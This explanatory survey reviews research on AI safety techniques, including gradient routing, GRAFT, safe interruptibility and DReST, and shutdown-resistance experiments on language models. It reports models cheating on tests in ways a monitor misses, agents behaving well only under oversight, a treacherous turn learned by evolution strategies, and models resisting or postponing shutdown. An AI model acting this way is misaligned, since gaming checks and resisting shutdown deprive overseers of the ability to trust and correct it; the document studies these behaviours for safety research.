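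- **Correct key:** PRoP followed the user's preference much better than the extra-input network on the reaching task, but the two were about equal on the simplest imitation task.
- **One bit wrong:** PRoP revealed far less of the preference than either alternative.
- **Random key:** PRoP and the extra-input network did about equally well at classifying digits.

In another test, which used 32-bit keys, a robot arm assembled sandwiches for 12 people. PRoP had the best average for both personalisation and privacy. However, its advantage in personalisation was not statistically significant against every alternative, and its clear advantage in privacy was over the autoencoder.

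One network can store only a limited number of preferences. When Christie and colleagues gave each user a different way of relabelling the digits, PRoP's performance stayed steady up to about 16 users, then fell roughly linearly as the number of users rose to 512. The network stayed the same size throughout, so a larger one might store more.

These experiments test the robot only against wrong keys. Someone who had the weights could instead search directly for scale factors that produce unusual behaviour, which might be much easier than guessing 128 bits. Encrypting the whole computation would give stronger protection, but Christie and colleagues found that it could make the network up to ten million times slower. The networks in their robot simulations had only 50,000 to 100,000 weights, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that now control some robots.

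### Earlier ideas for protecting a policy

Two earlier methods used a secret signal to protect a policy from theft. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. At regular intervals, they also trained it to respond to a secret sequence of readings that the game could never produce, such as a cart position beyond the end of the track. Each reading had one correct action, and a wrong action ended the episode. An owner who suspected theft could test an agent with this sequence. On this test, the watermarked agent scored the maximum of 500, while three unmarked agents averaged between 1.4 and 2.8. The watermark did not affect how well the agent balanced the pole.

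A thief could presumably block this test by rejecting impossible readings. Behzadan and Hsu point out that the same mechanism could give an agent a backdoor or a halt mode.

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, considered a thief who copies an agent by watching it. Their agent has two policies and picks one at random for each episode. An observer who cannot tell which is active learns a mixture of the two. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the copy may dither in front of it. Training makes this worse on purpose by maximising

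return of the agent − β × return of the copy

where β sets how much the owner cares about spoiling the copy. In a 10 × 10 grid that cost one point per step, the agent averaged −16.2 and its copy −44.3. Two ordinary policies with a similar return gave the thief a copy as good as the original.

The protected agent did worse than an optimal agent, which would have averaged about −9. The protection also depended on the observer having no memory, because an observer with memory can use the agent's earlier moves to work out which policy is active. In preliminary tests against such observers, Zhan and colleagues found only a fairly small gap between the agent and its copy.

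### Controlling where a network learns

Removing a behaviour is easy if it sits in its own module, but ordinary training tends to spread what a network learns across all its weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights learn from which examples. Training normally changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example:

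change in weight j = −η × mⱼ(x) × ∂L(x)/∂wⱼ

Here η is the learning rate, L(x) is the error on example x, and the mask mⱼ(x) is usually 1 or 0. A mask of 0 prevents that example from changing the weight, but the weight is still used to compute the answer.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on an agent in a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either one, and the designers wanted it to choose the diamond. In one version, the diamond's square and the ghost's square each had a 10% chance of being under oversight. If the agent finished on a square without oversight, the trainer learned only that it had reached one of the two, not which one. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, and the trainer could not hide this from it.

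A natural reward here is −1 for reaching the ghost under oversight and +1 for any other finish. Agents trained this way learned to avoid the ghost when it was under oversight and to walk to a nearby ghost when it was not. Leike and colleagues found the same kind of switch in Absent Supervisor. Discarding the episodes without feedback did not solve the problem, because agents failed to learn the best route to the diamond when oversight was below 40%.

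The routed agent had one module for diamonds, one for ghosts, and a gate that blended their outputs. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either square. When the trainer knew which square the agent had reached, only the matching module learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that module. The other episodes, about 90% of the total, updated the whole network as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues fixed the gate so that only the diamond module was active.

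The agent then headed for diamonds whether or not anyone could check. It learned three to four times faster than a comparison agent that trained on a random 10% of episodes with full feedback. The comparison agent eventually did better, by about 0.2 in average return, because the routed agent still walked into a ghost on the shortest path to a diamond. Its remaining module had been trained to reach diamonds but not to avoid ghosts.

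Labels on a tenth of the episodes were enough. Cloud and colleagues suggest this is because of an effect they call absorption, in which the labelled episodes build useful features in the right module. These features also help in similar unlabelled episodes, so the network has less need to learn them elsewhere. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) supports this idea with a variant of the method in language models, where unlabelled examples of the unwanted knowledge mostly updated the weights set aside for it.

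### Modules for authorised users

A developer can also keep the modules and turn them on only for some users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a large core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A virologist could use the model with the virology module on, while everyone else would use it with that module off. One training run provides all 16 combinations of the four modules, whereas the usual alternative is to train a separate model on filtered data for each combination.

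Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.60 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When only half the training data had labels, their method cut the average score on switched-off subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering did worse because the unlabelled virology papers stayed in the training data. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well.

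A model that is supposed to lack virology can still score 0.60 on virology papers because much of predicting them is predicting ordinary English. The score measures how well the model predicts text, so it doesn't directly show whether a user could get help with a dangerous task. The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though the two largest sizes had only one training run each. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method at the scale of leading models and do not know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would blur the boundary between modules.

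### GRAFT: removing learned cheating

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to cheat, for example by rewriting the test that grades it. Developers can use a monitor to flag cheating and reduce the reward for flagged answers, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model learn from each answer.

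GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Each training step works as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. With only the retain adapter on, it also answers "anchor" problems, on which it cannot cheat.
2. The monitor flags the cheating it recognises.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, as in ordinary GRPO, except that GRAFT compares its reward with the average for unflagged answers only:

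 advantage = (reward − mean reward of unflagged answers) ÷ standard deviation of all rewards in the group

4. The answers update the adapters according to the table below.

| Type of answer | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | No update | Double update |
| Unflagged | Normal update | Normal update |
| Anchor problem | Normal update | No update |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

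The change in step 3 keeps the retain adapter's training balanced. Suppose a group contains two flagged cheats and one honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and one honest failure with a reward of 0. Averaging all four rewards gives 0.75, so the two honest answers would have advantages of +0.25 and −0.75 before the division, and the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Averaging only the unflagged answers gives 0.5, so their advantages become +0.5 and −0.5.

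The double update compensates for flagged answers training one adapter instead of two. Without it, the model would learn detected cheats more slowly than undetected ones, and using the monitor would again favour undetected cheating.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic puzzle. Given the numbers 44, 19 and 35, for example, the model has to write an expression that equals 98. It returns a solution and a test, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that each number is used once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. Earlier supervised training had left the model cheating on 4.7% of attempts, which made it more likely to discover cheating during reinforcement learning.

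| Model | Share of attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged cheating | About 26%, all unflagged |
| GRAFT without routing, one adapter deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38%, of the kind the monitor flags |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the penalised model was honest. GRAFT also made the model better at solving the puzzle without cheating. On a version that made cheating impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's according to the paper's main results, but 19 points higher according to its more detailed figures (79.2% versus 60.2%).

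The version without routing had the same two adapters but updated both on every answer. It solved as many clean puzzles as GRAFT but still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so deleting half of the new neurons is not enough without routing.

These results are weaker evidence that GRAFT can remove cheating the monitor never catches, because there was little of it for the deletion to remove. The unflagged kinds of cheating did not become more common during training, probably because the model already had an easy cheat that earned full reward.

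Six toy tasks with a much smaller model test this better. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a bonus for padding its answer with words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor misses "indeed". Across the six tasks, GRAFT's models learned to cheat during training, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed both flagged and unflagged cheating. But when Ward and colleagues swapped the words that the monitor caught with those it missed in an addition task, the model still cheated about 60% of the time after the deletion.

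GRAFT can also hold back useful learning. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every prompt, so it never produced the honest answers that training was supposed to reward. When only half of the arithmetic puzzles allowed cheating, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

The reinforcement learning experiments use models with at most 8 billion weights and tasks with a single response. The monitors follow simple rules, while a company might well use another language model, whose mistakes would be less predictable. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Alex Cloud co-wrote this study, Roland and colleagues' study and the original work on gradient routing, so the three are not independent confirmation of one another.

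### Removed or only dormant?

A behaviour that never appears in tests may have been removed, or it may still appear in response to a trigger. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then drop the prompt at release. Dubiński and colleagues found that triggers can often still produce the behaviour after this training.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a removable module. They trained one adapter to show the unwanted behaviour, froze it while a second adapter learned the task, then discarded the first. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. In three experiments, they tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. These prompts often triggered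 misbehaviour in models trained with inoculation prompting, but revealed no new triggers in models trained with the basic adapter. A more elaborate version of the adapter, which preserved more of the wanted behaviour, left some clear triggers, though weaker ones.

Ward and colleagues tried a more direct prompt on Qwen3-32B. They trained the model to imitate programming records. Half of the records contained cheating, but only a fifth of the cheating records were labelled. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered records each cheated on about 30% of tasks. GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. These differences are large, but each method had only one training run. When the prompt did not ask for cheating, most methods, including GRAFT without routing, kept it below about 5%.

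Fine-tuning is a harder test than prompting, as the work on password locks showed. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 512 passages from each removed subject. A model that had learned everything and then received "unlearning" training recovered most of what it had lost. The models with a module switched off resisted relearning about as well as models that had never seen the data. The result was less clear when Cloud and colleagues removed virology knowledge from a model with 0.7 billion weights. At first, the deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than those of virology text. After some repair training and fine-tuning on two virology examples, the remaining damage was about six times larger for virology than for ordinary text.

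Cheating may be harder to remove permanently than knowledge of virology. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as working out the route to a ghost, from a disposition, such as the tendency to take that route. A model that can write a proper test can also write one that always passes, so deleting GRAFT's forget adapter can remove the tendency to cheat but not the skill. Cloud and colleagues warn that further training could change a model's disposition again, and developers often train their models further.

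Deletion also doesn't work when somebody still needs the behaviour. PRoP has to keep each user's preferences in the network, and a company that sells virology help to approved laboratories has to keep the virology module. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's weight from zero back to one restored the ability to its normal level. On a company's own servers, the protection therefore depends on controlling who can turn the module on. A company that publishes its model's weights can delete the module first, so that anyone who wants the ability has to train it back in.

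## Will an agent learn to avoid or seek its own switch?

Controlling who can operate a switch achieves little if the agent learns to interfere with the switch. An agent can learn this from ordinary reward whenever the switch changes how much reward the agent collects. Some learning algorithms remove the incentive, but the methods developers commonly use to train language models probably do not. Current language models usually stop when told to, and researchers disagree about how much the exceptions matter.

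### A stop button as an imposed policy

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts down the robot and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry. If a rescue earned the robot 2 instead, it would learn the opposite bias and wait outside for rain.

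To remove this bias, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a policy imposed on the agent, separate from the task it is learning. Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far. The function I(h), between 0 and 1, gives the strength of the call for an interruption, for example 1 when someone has pressed the button. A second number, θ, limits how often the agent responds. The agent then follows the interruption policy with probability θI(h) and its own policy π otherwise:

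interrupted policy(a | h) = θI(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) × π(a | h)

If someone has pressed the button and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy, π_INT, 90% of the time.

If an operator always stops a robot at the same doorway, the robot never learns what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop button fail some of the time. The probability that it works, θ, starts below 1, for example at 0.9, and rises towards 1 as the agent learns.

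They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not permanently distort what it learns. Assuming no further interruptions, they compare the return the agent's own policy would earn from each point in its actual, interrupted history with the best return possible from there. For any I and any interruption policy, some schedule of θ rising to 1 must make the difference shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time vanish. In both versions, the agent learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

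### When avoiding the button pays

A small example shows how an agent can fail this test. It has two states, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays 1 and leads to state 2 | Pays 0.9 and stays in state 1 |
| 2 | Pays 1 | Pays 0; an interruption forces this action |

Without interruptions, the agent should always choose a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose that an operator interrupts it in state 2 with probability θ. Even if we count only the first possible interruption, the value of always trying to choose a falls to

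1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2 − 0.5θ

This is 1.75 when θ is 0.5, and the true value is lower because the operator can interrupt again. An agent that stays in state 1 and always chooses b gets 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so staying away is the better policy for an agent that takes the interruptions into account. Such an agent never enters state 2, so the operator never interrupts it, and the value of its policy stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum forever.

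In this example, the agent avoids interruption by staying away from the one place where interruptions happen, since it has no button to break. An operator could easily mistake this avoidance for a harmless habit.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Sarsa is a standard algorithm that, like Q-learning, keeps a table of values, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. After every step, both algorithms move the value of the last action towards a target made of the reward r and the discounted value of the next state s′:

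Q-learning target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ actually taken next

Suppose the agent goes from state 1 to state 2 and the operator forces it to choose b. Q-learning still uses the value of the best action in state 2, which is a. It learns that Q(2, a) is 2, so

Q(1, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

Q(1, b) = 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9

The agent prefers a, and θ does not appear in the calculation. The forced action updates Q(2, b), which correctly records that b is a bad choice, but it does not change the value of entering state 2.

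Sarsa averages over what happens next, including the forced actions:

Q(1, a) = 1 + 0.5 × [θ × Q(2, b) + (1 − θ) × Q(2, a)]

Action b gives no reward in state 2, and the rewards after it are worth at most 2, or 1 after discounting. Q(2, b) therefore cannot exceed 1, and as θ approaches 1, Q(1, a) can be at most 1.5. Staying in state 1 is worth 1.8, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay there. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change called Safe-Sarsa. When the operator forces an action, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

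"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible in finite environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, which limits how quickly θ, the probability that it obeys an interruption, can rise. One suitable schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c makes the agent obey more interruptions but leaves less room for exploration.

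Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must resist interruption. Their framework handles planned interruptions less well. If an operator shuts a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand, but an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to.

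### The learning objective decides

Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it follows, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn the value of a different one. Leike and colleagues suggested that this difference explained why only one of them ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the on-policy/off-policy difference does not explain it.

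They add one function to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. It covers Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, but also a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects a robot's whole policy before letting it move. An algorithm's response to the modification depends on the objective it pursues:

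| What the algorithm tries to find | Example | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|
| The best value if every chosen action took place | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| The value of the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa, much like Safe-Sarsa | Ignores them |
| The value of the actions that actually took place | Empirical Sarsa, the usual kind | Allows for them in later steps but not the current one |
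| The policy with the highest total reward | Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and favour those that score best | Allows for them everywhere |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, so the on-policy distinction cannot be the explanation.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a task with an oversight rule. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Doing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and gives the agent a penalty of 3. The last column follows from these rules.

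| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that did the task properly everywhere would average 1.8. Evolution strategies produced agents that scored higher by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of treacherous turn. It appeared in all 100 training runs, with no demonstrations and no planted trigger, although evolution strategies needed far more training data than the other algorithms. PPO never learned the turn in the shopkeeper's world, but this task has only three states and much less to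 explore.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa had the worst scores, but they may be the agents a supervisor should want. Both kept trying to exploit the flaw openly, so anyone watching would know that the reward needed fixing.

The off-switch gridworld, designed by Leike and colleagues, gives an agent a more direct way to interfere with its switch. The agent must pass through a square where, half the time, an interruption stops it for the rest of the episode. It can first detour to a button that disables the off switch. In Langlois and Everitt's slightly modified version, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch enabled, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between the two strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to a fixed learning rate.

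Algorithms that ignore interruptions can also ignore harmful changes to their own behaviour. In another gridworld, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and its goal. Drinking it brings a small reward but replaces most of the agent's later actions with random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa treat drunkenness like an operator's interruption, since both replace the action the agent chose. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, but has to know in advance which changes the agent should take into account.

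### What this suggests for PPO and GRPO

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, are one family of such algorithms. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) say that safe interruptibility does not work with this family. They cite Leike and colleagues' results in the off-switch gridworld, where A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to resist shutdown, while Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, allowed it.

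GRPO should behave like A2C, though this is an inference from its update rule and not an experimental result. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a task. In two, it disables the off switch and finishes. In the other four, it leaves the switch alone; the operator stops two of these, and the other two finish. A finished attempt earns 1 and a stopped one earns 0, so the average reward is 2/3. Both attempts that disabled the switch have an advantage of +1/3, while the four that left it alone have an average advantage of −1/6. Training therefore makes disabling the switch more likely, although nobody intended to reward it. PPO should have the same effect if it calculates advantages from the rewards agents actually receive, including those from interrupted attempts.

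The pressure exists only if interruptions happen during training, they reduce the agent's reward, and the agent can discover a way to avoid them. A developer could discard the interrupted attempts, which would remove the pressure in this example because all the remaining attempts earn a reward of 1. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding them is likely to introduce its own bias. For instance, if operators mostly stop attempts that are going wrong, the remaining data will make a risky method look safe.

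Policy gradient methods can also fail to find the policy with the highest reward when something modifies their actions. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, on a problem with three actions whose rewards were 1, 0 and −1, where the environment tended to execute the actions the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and received an average reward of 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better actions and received −0.54, slightly less than the −0.46 of algorithms that ignored the modification. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to later work, so it is too early to predict confidently how PPO or GRPO would behave.

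Thornley and colleagues point out that a safely interruptible algorithm only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent could still generalise badly and resist shutdown once people start using it.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Another approach changes what the agent values. Under utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, the designer adds a correction to the agent's payoff so that it expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button:

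correction = expected payoff if nobody presses − expected payoff if someone presses

If the agent expects 10 from continuing and 2 from stopping, the correction is 8. With probability p of a press, its expected total is

p × (2 + 8) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10

The total does not depend on p, so the agent gains nothing by guarding the button or by pressing it.

However, the correction also removes any reason to prepare for a shutdown. The total always equals the expected payoff when nobody presses the button, so nothing that matters only after a press can affect the agent's choices. If maintaining the button's wiring reduces the payoff by 0.1, it lowers the total from 10 to 9.9, so the agent doesn't maintain it. Thornley and colleagues, summarising a 2015 analysis by Soares and others, say that the agent acts as though shutdown were impossible and has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut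 down safely. Safely interruptible agents have a similar problem, as the example of the robot with the 2 a.m. shutdown showed.

Some researchers have gone further and proposed making shutdown the agent's goal, so that it does useful work in order to be shut down. Thornley and colleagues object that such an agent might behave badly on purpose to make people shut it down, or do serious harm to ensure that nobody could turn it back on.

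### Training an agent to be neutral about how long it runs

Thornley and colleagues want an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. They define preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Their training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small gridworld many times in a row without any memory of its earlier attempts. It collects coins, and it can step on a button that delays the end of the run. On attempt i, a coin worth c earns

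reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here n is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest coin total it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two possible run lengths. Before its fifth attempt, the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. The multiplier is now 0.9¹ = 0.9 for another long run and 0.9⁻¹ ≈ 1.11 for a short one. An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths, but an agent without one does best by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as many coins as that length allows. Dividing by m prevents the long run from earning a larger reward just because it leaves time for more coins.

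In one of the gridworlds, a run normally lasts two steps, which is long enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing the button adds a third step, so the agent can reach a coin worth 4. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and always takes the most valuable coin it can reach.

Thornley and colleagues measure neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

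where p(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0. They measure usefulness as the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Their first agents were simple and stored their policies in tables. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 small gridworlds and tested them on 200 others with new designs. The comparison agents received each coin's unadjusted value as reward.

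| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents were more useful in the training gridworlds, but the DReST agents did better in the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds. A neutrality of 0.75 still means a clear bias, about the same as choosing one of two lengths 79% of the time.

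The zeros in the table are relevant to the inference about PPO because, with ordinary reward, PPO produced agents that settled almost completely on one run length in every gridworld. Cullen and colleagues also gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, similar choices in words. They trained it with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. With ordinary reward, the model pressed the delay button in all 1,000 test questions. With DReST, it pressed the button in 436 and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen.

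### From coin flips to leaving the button alone

Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing run lengths at random would not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because real decisions seldom let an agent pick its run length outright. Such decisions usually just change the odds of a longer or shorter run, and changing those odds often means giving something up.

Suppose a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 10, and each is equally likely, for an average of 6. By tampering with the off switch, the agent can raise the chance of a long run to 90%, but it loses one coin either way. Its average becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so an agent that maximises expected coins will tamper. A neutral agent compares runs of the same length. Tampering gives it 1 coin instead of 2 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone. Thornley has proved that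 agents with the intended preferences behave this way if they meet certain other conditions.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a June 2026 update by Cullen's team, tested this on two larger language models. In the test questions, influencing the shutdown raised the expected score overall but lowered the expected score for each run length. DReST training had not included questions of this kind.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before → after | Questions where this was the likeliest answer, before → after |
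|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The results in the right-hand column look better, but a model that samples its answers, as language models usually do, would still give something up to influence its shutdown in 23% to 30% of cases, when the theory requires that it never do so.

Neutrality also gives an agent no reason to leave the switch alone when tampering carries no penalty. In a control test where influencing the shutdown had no penalty, the trained Qwen model became nearly indifferent to doing so. The trained Llama model avoided influencing the shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every run length. A reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that neutrality alone does not stop an agent from creating other agents, but argues that exact copies would be neutral too and that the agent would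 not give up anything to hide the attempt.

### Do language models stop when told to?

Several research groups have tested whether ordinary language models, which have not had DReST training, accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

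OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. A direct instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argue that the models had conflicting instructions and no clear guidance on which mattered more. When they told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request the next problem, all resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, resistance also disappeared when the models were told that the operators would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival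 should presumably have resisted more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda caution that resistance could reappear in a modified test or a larger sample.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming tasks and asked the models to respond. The requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning about the token budget. To rule out the excuse that a request might be fake, the researchers gave each model a tool to check the operator's digital signature. They ran 63,000 tests.

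Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran both sets of tasks without the signature tool, and planted fake requests in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Did not comply, signature tool available | Did not comply, no signature tool | Stopped by a planted request |
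|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check the sender, a model that stops readily for its operator tends to stop for a stranger too. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always obeyed real requests to stop, but it also obeyed planted ones in 26 of 32 cases. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but also 23% of the real ones. The signature tool seems to have helped a good deal, but the models that had it also received instructions that named the trusted operator and listed "terminate" as an available action, which may account for some of the improvement.

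In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. Some models wrote that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its completed fix. It treated a token-budget warning, which told it to stop at once, as a reason to hurry. In the first set of programming tasks, about half of the non-compliant responses included no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

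The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other language models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged 95% or higher for the programming tasks. For the developer sessions they averaged 79%, close to the 81% for transcripts of real use. The tests also measured only how an agent responded to a request. As Biyani and colleagues note, an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would score as fully compliant.

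### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. But many arguments about AI risk depend on the claim that people could not shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, and he doubts that this resistance is much evidence for that claim. Schlatter and colleagues' single study tested one task, which involved no serious harm. Most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions removed it.

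*ShutdownMod* answers part of Thorstad's objection. It covers several kinds of programming work and six kinds of request, and it found non-compliance in more than one company's models, sometimes after the models had confirmed who was asking. But non-compliance rates with a signature check were mostly low, and nothing terrible would have happened if a model had kept working. The paper therefore doesn't answer the objection's main point, that finishing a bug fix is far from causing a catastrophe.

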